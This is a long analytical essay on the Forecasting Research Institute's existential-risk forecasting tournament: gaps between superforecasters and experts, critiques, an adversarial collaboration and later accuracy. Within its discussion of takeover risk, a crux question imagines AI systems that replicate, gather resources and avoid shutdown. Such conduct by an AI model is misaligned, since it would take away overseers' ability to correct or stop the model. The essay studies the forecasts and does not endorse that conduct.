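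Moving risk from one category to another could most easily change which cause the domain experts ranked second. The biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a 1% risk. If a little under half of that was the risk of an AI releasing a pathogen, which is consistent with Williams's suggestion about their reasoning, counting that part under AI would drop engineered pathogens to third, behind nuclear weapons at 0.55%.

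### What outside evaluators criticised

The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes expert evaluations of research papers, released *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) at the end of July 2024 and a second evaluation three days later. It later asked the AI model Claude to compare FRI's 2023 working paper with the 2025 journal article and check which of the evaluators' points the authors had taken up. *Deep Analysis*, apparently the result, lists the criticisms but carries a warning that nobody has verified it.

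According to this list, the evaluators thought that FRI's confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, that its averaging methods were inappropriate, and that it had not tested its results statistically or estimated how the forecasts depended on one another. They criticised the lack of training for participants and asked FRI to share its data. They also raised questions about how FRI had chosen its experts and framed its questions, the people who dropped out, and the best way to ask for forecasts of rare events.

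Readers of the announcement had already noticed that the confidence intervals were narrow. For the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk, the top of the 95% interval was only twice the bottom. FRI calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which draws many new groups at random from the existing answers, allowing repeats, and records how much the median changes between groups. A narrow interval means that another group of similar superforecasters would probably have given a similar median. It does not account for each forecaster's own uncertainty or the chance that they are all wrong in the same direction.

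The missing analysis of dependence between each person's estimates matters most for the ranking. People who worried more about one risk tended to worry more about the others, so the natural test is to compare each person's estimates for AI and nuclear weapons and count how many put AI higher. If the 88 superforecasters had each ranked the two by tossing a coin, about 44 would have put AI first, and a count of 54 or more would be unlikely. This test would not depend on how high or low each person's estimates were.

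The evaluators also asked whether the earlier estimates in FRI's background material had influenced the answers. This could change the order as well as the level, because the usual earlier estimate was much higher for AI than for nuclear weapons. If participants moved partway towards these estimates, some of AI's lead in 2022 came from them. The superforecasters cannot have moved far, since their median for AI was about a thirteenth of the 5% that appeared most often in the material. But even a small pull towards 5% would greatly raise an estimate of 0.1%. The tournament had no group that forecast without seeing the earlier estimates.

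FRI's researchers did not publish a written reply to the evaluations, according to *Deep Analysis*. The journal article comes with data and code for repeating the analysis, but it keeps the medians and bootstrapped intervals and adds no new statistical tests. It also leaves out most of the working paper's discussion of how to ask about tiny probabilities, including the odds experiment. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in the abstract that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can anticipate rare or unprecedented events. *Deep Analysis* judges that the journal's reviewers probably prompted most of the changes, since the article was accepted only a few months after the evaluations appeared.

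The tournament resembled the Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously over several rounds and see a controlled summary of the others' answers between rounds. But tournament participants could see one another's forecasts early and did not have to stay anonymous after the first stage. The authors now write that this may have been a mistake, because people find it easier to change their minds in private.

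## Why superforecasters and experts stayed apart

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during the four months of debate, although it had offered money for persuading others. The size of the remaining gap between superforecasters and experts depends on the measure used.

For extinction by 2100, the gap in percentage points was widest for AI, at 2.62. As a ratio, it was about eight for AI, seven for nuclear weapons and 100 for engineered pathogens, where only seven biorisk experts answered. The ratios also vary with the date and the death toll:

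| Domain experts' median as a multiple of the superforecasters' | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
| Extinction by nuclear weapons | 20 | 12 | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |

The ratio of the experts' forecast to the superforecasters' for extinction by AI shrinks over the century, but the gap in percentage points grows from 0.02 in 2030 to 2.62 in 2100. Percentage points are the better measure for someone deciding how much to spend, because expected deaths rise in proportion to them. Ratios are better for comparing how people reason about very small probabilities. Nuclear catastrophe has the smallest ratio of the four forecasts in the table, with the experts' figure about twice the superforecasters' at every date. But by 2100 the gap in percentage points is wider for nuclear catastrophe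 (8% for experts against 4% for superforecasters) than for extinction by AI.

Participants who rated one risk high tended to rate the others high, which suggests that part of the gap on AI is not specific to AI. Experts from outside the nuclear field, most of them AI specialists, gave a median probability of extinction by nuclear weapons 2.6 times the superforecasters'. If the AI specialists rated every risk 2.6 times as high as the superforecasters did, reasons specific to AI would account for the remaining factor of about three in the gap on AI. This estimate is rough, because the AI specialists' own nuclear median may have differed from the mixed group's.

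### When advanced AI would arrive

The superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, which could in principle account for the whole gap on AI. If one forecaster gave AGI a 13% chance and another was certain of it, their estimates of extinction risk from AI would differ almost eightfold even if they agreed on how dangerous AGI would be.

FRI's postmortem survey allows a test, because it asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. It also asked about transformative AI, which it defined as AI that brings a year in which the world economy grows to more than 115% of its previous peak. Hadshar compares the answers with the tournament forecasts of the same people, 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 domain experts:

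| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

When forecasters assumed AGI by 2070, the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' for 2100 fell only from 8.9 to 6, and the gap grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. If every superforecaster had been certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median would presumably have risen to 1%, still half of what the experts gave without that assumption. Timelines therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

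The wording of the question makes even this effect uncertain. During the tournament, FRI asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction. In the postmortem survey, it asked for the probability of human extinction given AGI and did not name a cause, so a participant who read the question literally would have included nuclear war and pandemics. The survey estimates, 1% from superforecasters and 6% from experts, are the same as the tournament estimates that superforecasters and domain experts gave for extinction from all causes. Most participants probably took the survey question to be about AI, as Hadshar does. If they didn't, assuming AGI may have changed their views very little.

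The groups' estimates were much closer when the end date moved to 2200. The superforecasters added 2 percentage points of extinction risk for the century after 2100, and the experts added 1. The superforecasters seem to have expected AGI to take much longer to become deadly, if it ever did.

The experts also gave extinction a lower probability given transformative AI (3%) than given AGI (6%). This is surprising, since transformative AI was defined by 15% annual growth in the world economy, which has never happened and would presumably require very capable machines. The difference may be noise, because there were only 23 experts and few of them probably spent long on the survey.

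### Who joined and who left

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that people who already worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for such a study. If so, the median AI-risk estimate across the whole profession is probably lower than the tournament's expert median.

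How much lower the expert median would be without those who had attended an effective altruism meetup depends on what the other 58% thought. In the most extreme case, every attendee gave a higher estimate than every other expert, and the median of the rest would be the estimate at the 29th percentile of the full group. In the same case, removing the superforecasters who had attended would shift their median much less, to about the 45th percentile. Separate medians for people inside and outside the movement would show how much of the gap comes from recruitment.

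The nuclear forecasts don't fit this explanation well. A commenter on FRI's announcement expected experts recruited from the movement to give a low probability of extinction by nuclear war, but the nuclear experts' estimate was more than five times Ord's.

Another commenter on the announcement thought personality explained the selection. Superforecasters already spend their free time on forecasting tournaments, but joining one is unusual for a working scientist. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which suggests that many experts had doubts about joining. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity this century. The commenter proposed giving participants personality tests and recruiting a third group of university staff and doctoral students who work on unrelated subjects.

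*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found the same pattern within the profession. Many respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least were the least worried about a catastrophe. People may become concerned once they understand the arguments, or people who are already concerned may read more about safety. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, but persuading sceptics to study the arguments and then surveying them again might.

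Selection can explain why the groups started far apart, but it explains less well why they stayed apart. People who joined because of strong convictions would still be harder to persuade, and the many departures left the superforecasters with fewer opponents to debate. One participant thought attrition had contributed to the deadlock but other causes mattered more, including biases that led experts to rate the risks too high and superforecasters to rate them too low.

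### The participants who best predicted the others

The results so far don't show that the gap arose because one group was better at forecasting. The two groups were about equally accurate on the short-run questions that have resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament. For the distant questions, the only scores available are reciprocal ones, which measure how well a participant predicted other people's forecasts.

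The 16 superforecasters and five AI experts with the highest reciprocal scores disagreed less than the full groups about AI risk by 2100, but not about the risk of extinction by AI by 2050. For extinction by 2100, the experts' 0.24% was 2.7 times the superforecasters' 0.088%, compared with 7.9 times for the full groups. They were closer still on an AI catastrophe by 2100, at 3% and 1.82%. For extinction by 2050, the experts gave 0.08% and the superforecasters 0.002%, a ratio of 40, which is about the same as for the full groups.

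Hadshar does not give these participants' nuclear forecasts, so whether AI still came first among them has to be inferred. It probably did for 2100 among the 16 superforecasters. FRI found that people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates for every risk, so these 16 probably put extinction by nuclear weapons below the 0.074% given by all superforecasters, and hence below their own 0.088% for AI. The order for 2050 is doubtful. Their AI figure was a fifth of the 0.01% that all superforecasters gave nuclear weapons, so AI came first only if their nuclear figure was less than a fifth of the full group's. Five experts are too few to draw conclusions from.

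Hadshar points out a problem with treating the superforecasters' higher scores as evidence that their lower risk estimates are more likely to be right. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, and the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may simply have known one another's opinions.

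Reciprocal scoring also puts worried participants at a disadvantage when most others aren't worried. A participant who gives AI a 20% chance of ending humanity, and assumes that others roughly agree, will overestimate the superforecaster and expert medians and score badly, even if 20% is correct. The link between low estimates and high scores would therefore appear in any tournament where most forecasts were low.

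Other forecasters with good records gave much higher estimates of AI risk than the superforecasters did. In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, Samotsvety, a team that has done well in forecasting competitions, published a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. People might survive a takeover, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' medians of 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for catastrophe, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Hadshar lists a 1.9% chance of extinction by AI by 2100 from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public. That is five times the superforecasters' median and close to the experts'.

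A commenter on FRI's announcement noticed that Samotsvety, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all stood out in Scott Alexander's 2023 forecasting contest, and that all three rated AI risk higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter also warned that the sample was tiny and that such people often belong to the same communities, which confounds the comparison. Still, the example shows that skill at short-run forecasting doesn't reliably lead to low estimates of AI risk.

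### Forecasts that nobody will check in time

In their 2025 article, Karger and colleagues explain the deadlock by the way people look for evidence. They write that it would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesian agents, who weigh each piece of evidence and update their probabilities accordingly, but less so if they had limited capacity for reasoning and looked mainly for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. Forecasters whose predictions will be tested within two years risk embarrassment, so they have a reason to take opposing arguments seriously, but a forecast about 2100 carries hardly any such risk.

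They offer two pieces of evidence. First, strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. FRI had found surprisingly high agreement on 45 short-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. Second, the strong proponents overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, as one would expect if they mostly talked to people who shared their views.

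Both findings have other possible explanations. Someone who expects the danger to come from far more capable systems than those of the 2020s could sincerely make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. Both findings also concern only the people who worried most. Sceptics can look for confirmation of their views too, and their low forecasts for 2100 are no more likely to embarrass them during their careers.

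Bayes' rule also makes the deadlock less puzzling than the article suggests. Under the rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by how much more likely that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% and an expert who puts it at 3% learn something that both consider five times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it is not. Their estimates would rise to about 1.9% and 13%. The ratio of their odds would still be about eight, but the gap in percentage points would have more than quadrupled.

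Sharing evidence brings people's estimates closer together when only one of them already had it. Treating the other person's estimate as evidence also helps, since a careful expert's 3% is a reason to doubt one's own 0.38%. Few participants changed their estimates much, which suggests that they either knew most of the arguments already or didn't give much weight to their opponents' judgment. The second possibility would fit Karger and colleagues' account, but it would also fit superforecasters having sound reasons to distrust experts' long-range forecasts.

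### Debate by written comment

Several participants blamed the tournament's format. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that respondents typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament but had many questions to answer. Forty hours spread over 15 questions would leave less than three hours for each, including reading and writing.

One participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, said that conversations had often taught both people something and changed their views, but perhaps never in a comment thread where people reply at different times. This participant had wanted to set up calls to discuss the assumptions behind the disagreements. Another found other people's notes hard to follow because many were rushed, and suggested teams of three to five people. A third wondered whether putting experts and superforecasters on separate teams had encouraged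 tribal stubbornness.

McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI risk more seriously than most, admitted he had been unprepared. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many members consider AI a grave danger, that he had mostly forgotten that some intelligent people thought recent advances were hype. Astral Codex Ten suggested that many participants, possibly including some of the AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. On this view, a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough.

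All these criticisms imply that the two sides would have moved closer with more time, better explanations and real conversation. FRI tested this in April and May 2023.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration among 22 people. In this kind of project, people who disagree work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had written good rationales. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put it above 10%. FRI found them through the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation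 that paid for the project, and through a wider search.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Skeptics read a series of essays on the case for concern, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists, including some from the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group in which each tried to summarise the other's position. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

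The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, just before the project began. Much of the small convergence therefore came from the news rather than the discussions. At the end, the highest forecast among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the two groups still did not overlap.

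FRI chose the collaboration's participants because they disagreed, so the 167-fold gap between them at the end was far wider than the gap between the tournament's typical expert and typical superforecaster. The collaboration shows how the most divided people responded to better conditions, and others may respond differently.

Most participants understood the other side. After the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments for each position, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants correctly reported that skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everybody, that many things would all have to go wrong, and that most arguments for AI risk were theoretical. Skeptics correctly reported that concerned participants saw alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, as technically hard and unsolved. They also named the commercial pressure on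 developers and the possibility that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power and resources. Three of the 11 concerned participants were still dissatisfied with how well the skeptics understood them, and one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group's understanding. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach than the ability to summarise an argument.

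People often still disagree after an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The FRI team later published a journal article titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

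### What would change their minds by 2030

Participants and staff proposed about 250 "cruxes", events whose occurrence or absence might change people's forecasts. FRI turned the most promising ones into questions, nearly all of which will resolve by 2030. For each, participants gave the probability of the event and their forecast of an AI catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers then calculated the forecast for the case where it didn't happen, since the two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each case, must average to the participant's current forecast.

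They then scored each question by its value of information, or how much a person should expect the answer to change their forecast. A question scores highly if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecast a lot. In the report's example, Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would then raise her forecast to 28%. If that doesn't happen, she must lower her forecast to 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

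A similar measure, the value of discrimination, shows how much closer two people should expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer to a question. The table gives the medians for some of the most informative questions. Each number is a separate median, so the rows don't average out exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | AI catastrophe risk if yes / if no (concerned) | Chance (skeptics) | AI catastrophe risk if yes / if no (skeptics) |
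|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their views | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Progress in technologies that could cause extinction | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

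The question that would narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could replicate and survive on its own. A positive finding would raise the median skeptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%. A negative one would slightly reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

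The effect could hardly have been bigger, because anyone who updates consistently must expect their future forecasts to average out to their current one. If a skeptic at 0.1% thought there was more than a 10% chance of being above 1% in 2030, that average would already exceed 0.1%. Skeptics could therefore expect large changes only from events they considered unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues also note that they could not estimate how far a run of surprises would close the gap, because no one gave forecasts for several events happening together.

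Concerned participants cared most about whether alignment was working, while skeptics cared most about deadly technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. Six of the questions had no value for the median participant in either group. These included some that often come up in public debate, such as whether US economic growth would average more than 4% until 2030, whether AI would write academic review articles and popular apps, and whether governments would require tests of AI models before release.

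Superforecasters and experts in the tournament often agreed about the near future, which also suggested that their disagreement about extinction had other sources. They did differ by five years on when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with medians of 2035 and 2030 respectively. But the collaboration's results suggest that settling such differences would leave nearly all of the disagreement about extinction in place.

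### Differences in the long run and in worldview

The skeptics put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. Both defined it as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The skeptics still put an existential catastrophe at 0.12%. This is a stronger test of whether timelines explain the disagreement than the postmortem survey, because the skeptics expected powerful AI rather than assuming it to answer a question. Their 90% doesn't conflict with the superforecasters' 13% for 2070, which came from a larger group before GPT-4 and used a different definition. Some skeptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that many tasks would still require people.

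The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that it was unclear whether the question covered people who follow the advice of AI systems that serve them faithfully, or people who gradually turn themselves into machines. Some of the 405-year difference may therefore come from participants interpreting the question differently.

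The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. A skeptic told the researchers, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Similarly, in the earlier postmortem answers, moving the end date from 2100 to 2200 brought superforecasters and experts much closer together.

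The question of whether a few survivors would count mattered a great deal in the tournament's rationales, but it doesn't fully explain the difference in dates. FRI also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years before 2100. The concerned group gave this 32% and the skeptics 1%. The skeptics' estimate was about eight times their estimate of existential catastrophe, so they thought humanity would probably survive such an event, but the two groups were still 31 points apart.

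Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to broader views of how the world works. Skeptics tended to reason that the world usually changes slowly, so human extinction within a lifetime is very unlikely. Concerned participants reasoned from the history of species. Many large mammals died out when humans reached new continents, and AI more intelligent than people might cause human extinction too. Each side could describe the other's reasoning, but no event before 2030 could show which was right.

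The groups also disagreed about how far to trust a long argument. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on a chain of theoretical steps, such as that AI will become superhuman, have goals that differ from ours, and then seek power. Skeptics pointed out that every step could fail and that such arguments had often been wrong. One of them compared predictions of doom to the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of being true given the steps before it, the conclusion has only a 33% chance, and with 50% for each step it has about 3%. A concerned participant replied that survival also requires many things to go right. Breaking either outcome into steps can make it look unlikely, so multiplying probabilities doesn't settle which side has the burden of proof.

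Among the 2030 questions, the median skeptic would respond most to whether superforecasters changed their minds about AI risk, and the concerned group to whether respected alignment researchers changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence than that they would simply follow their peers. Either way, each group would respond most to people it already trusted, but the tournament had mostly offered it the other group's arguments.

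## How accurate the forecasters have been, and what that does to the ranking

By the middle of 2025, some of the tournament's short-run questions had resolved, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could compare superforecasters and experts by their accuracy as well as their arguments. FRI had designed the tournament with this in mind. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* says FRI would pay the prizes for accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions after those dates.

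In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a report on the 38 questions that had resolved by then. They concern biological weapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. FRI wrote 59 questions but counts 172 in all, presumably because it asked many of them for several dates and counts each date separately.

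### Two groups with nearly the same score

FRI found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. Superforecasters had almost exactly the same score as experts forecasting in their own fields.

Both did much better than FRI's sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. This is a modest reason to trust the participants' ranking of the risks over the public's, which put nuclear weapons far ahead of AI for 2030 and level with it for 2100.

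Individual participants did no better than two simple methods, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says these methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

Brier scores do little to show who judges rare disasters well, because forecasts of 1% and 5% both score almost perfectly if nothing happens. Older nuclear forecasts are hard to judge for the same reason. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists a 2005 survey in which 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that would be the result four times out of five even if the forecast were right.

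The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It probably also beat the no-change method, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat trend extrapolation. The tournament's ranking uses group medians, so this result counts in its favour. But a median only cancels errors in different directions, and most of the errors on AI were in the same direction.

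### Faster AI than either group expected

FRI asked what the best AI scores would be on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. MATH covers competition mathematics, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. FRI also asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, ten years earlier than the median superforecaster had expected and five years earlier than the median expert had.

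| Probability given to what actually happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold level by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, each result should shift some trust towards the experts' picture of AI progress. The four results are far from independent, because the rapid improvement of large language models explains the benchmark results and probably much of the Olympiad result too. The combined evidence may therefore amount to little more than a single factor of two to four, rather than the factor of about 65 that four independent results would give. It is also much stronger evidence about how fast AI improves than about whether advanced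 AI would kill everyone.

The experts were surprised as well, only less so. An average of 24.6% means they thought these results fairly unlikely.

The experts did much better on the AI questions, but the two groups' overall scores were level. This is partly because both groups were too optimistic on the climate questions, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

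The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did on both subjects, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI. Skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had defended a similar approach, arguing that the world usually changes slowly. That approach is sound for most questions, which is also why the no-change method scored so well. But a ranking compares AI with other hazards, and an error about one hazard can move it above or below another even when the forecaster's average accuracy is good.

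Other AI forecasts from the tournament were low compared with specialists' estimates. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares them with figures from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. Epoch estimated that spending on the largest training runs would grow by between 34% and 91.4% a year. The superforecasters expected 6.4% to 11%, and the experts, here including those from outside AI, expected 5.7% to 19.5%. Over eight years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 2.3, while 34% a year multiplies it by more than ten. Anyone who expected such slow growth would naturally expect advanced AI to arrive late.

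Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a different group, whose median forecasts for several AI benchmarks in 2025 came much closer. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests computer hacking skills, and nearly 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. They were forecasting a nearer date and had seen the models of late 2024, so the comparison does not show that they were more skilled than the 2022 forecasters.

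### Accuracy and views about extinction

FRI divided the participants into four equal groups by their short-run accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of each risk by 2100. The most accurate quarter did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the others. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' order, which puts nuclear weapons second for extinction, to the domain experts' order, which puts engineered pathogens second.

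The missing correlation is weak evidence, because a score from 38 questions, many of them about events that did not happen, is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero. The score also mixes subjects, so someone who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen could have ended up in the middle of the scale and still have had better grounds for an opinion about AI. A more direct test would compare accuracy on the AI questions with estimates of AI risk, although there are few such questions so far and one piece of news affected most of them.

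Critics of such estimates can use this result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted in 2026, argues that probabilities of extinction by AI do not come from any validated model or method, unlike almost every other numerical forecast people encounter. One of its authors advises FRI's panel on AI and considers the panel very valuable, so the objection is specific to extinction. The tournament might have validated its forecasters if those who were right about 2024 agreed about 2100, but so far they do not. Ranking the risks takes less precision than assigning them probabilities, but readers still need some reason to trust the people who produced the ranking.

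### The superforecasters' order with shorter timelines

If the superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, their ranking may also understate AI risk, because their estimate of that risk partly depends on when advanced AI arrives. Their answers to the postmortem survey allow an estimate of how much. They gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 and put extinction by 2100 at 1% if it did. The same people's median for extinction by AI, without assuming AGI by 2070, was 0.225%.

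For a single consistent forecaster, the overall risk is an average of the risk with AGI by 2070 and the risk without it, weighted by how likely each case is. Writing r for the risk without it:

0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × r

This gives r = 0.095% ÷ 0.87, or about 0.11%. This is not zero because AGI could still arrive between 2070 and 2100, and some forecasters thought less capable systems could do great harm. We can now change only the chance of AGI by 2070, keeping the 1% and the 0.11% fixed. The superforecasters' median for extinction by nuclear weapons was 0.074%.

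| Chance of AGI by 2070 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | Multiple of the nuclear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (their own) | 0.225% | 3 |
| 50% | 0.55% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 0.91% | 12 |

Faster AI progress does not change the superforecasters' ranking of extinction risks, but it widens AI's lead. Even at 90%, their estimate for AI would stay below a third of the AI experts' 3%, which agrees with the earlier finding that timelines explain only part of the disagreement.

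A 50% chance is no longer an extreme assumption. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI surveys repeatedly. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The typical expert on the panel therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at around 40%, half of 80%. The panel's definition is demanding, since an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. But it differs from the 2022 definition, which required cheap AI that could replace human labour entirely or transform the world as deeply.

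Shorter AGI timelines affect the ranking for catastrophe more than the ranking for extinction. The superforecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 4% from nuclear weapons and 2.13% from AI. FRI did not publish a forecast of catastrophe given AGI, but if the estimate for an AI catastrophe grows in the same proportion as the estimate for extinction, AI would overtake nuclear weapons once the chance of AGI by 2070 passed about 35%. At 50%, the AI figure would be about 5.2%. The superforecasters' ranking of nuclear weapons first for catastrophe was already less secure than their ranking of AI first for extinction, and it depends quite heavily on a timeline that many forecasters have since shortened.

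These figures are approximate. The 13%, the 1% and the 0.225% are separate medians, so the 0.11% inferred from them may not match any one superforecaster's opinion. The 0.074% for nuclear extinction comes from the full group of superforecasters, while the AI figures come from the smaller group that answered the postmortem survey. The survey also asked about extinction given AGI without naming a cause, so some of the 1% may belong to other hazards. In the most extreme case, the AI estimate would stay at 0.225% even assuming AGI is developed, which is still three times the nuclear estimate.

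The definition of advanced AI makes little difference. The superforecasters gave transformative AI, the kind that brings explosive economic growth, a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, and gave the same 1% chance of extinction if it did. Repeating the calculation gives an extinction risk of 0.60% if the chance of transformative AI is 50%, and 0.92% if it is 90%.

The 1% might rise, though, because AGI that arrived in 2030 would have seventy years to cause extinction before 2100. Superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 put extinction by 2200 at 3%. Taking 3% as an upper limit and multiplying it by a 90% chance of AGI gives 2.7%, close to the AI experts' figure. On the other hand, the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100 and still put the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, at 0.12%. FRI had chosen them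 for their low estimates, but they show that people can expect fast progress without expecting much danger. Their estimate would put AI only slightly ahead of nuclear weapons, which the superforecasters put at 0.074%.

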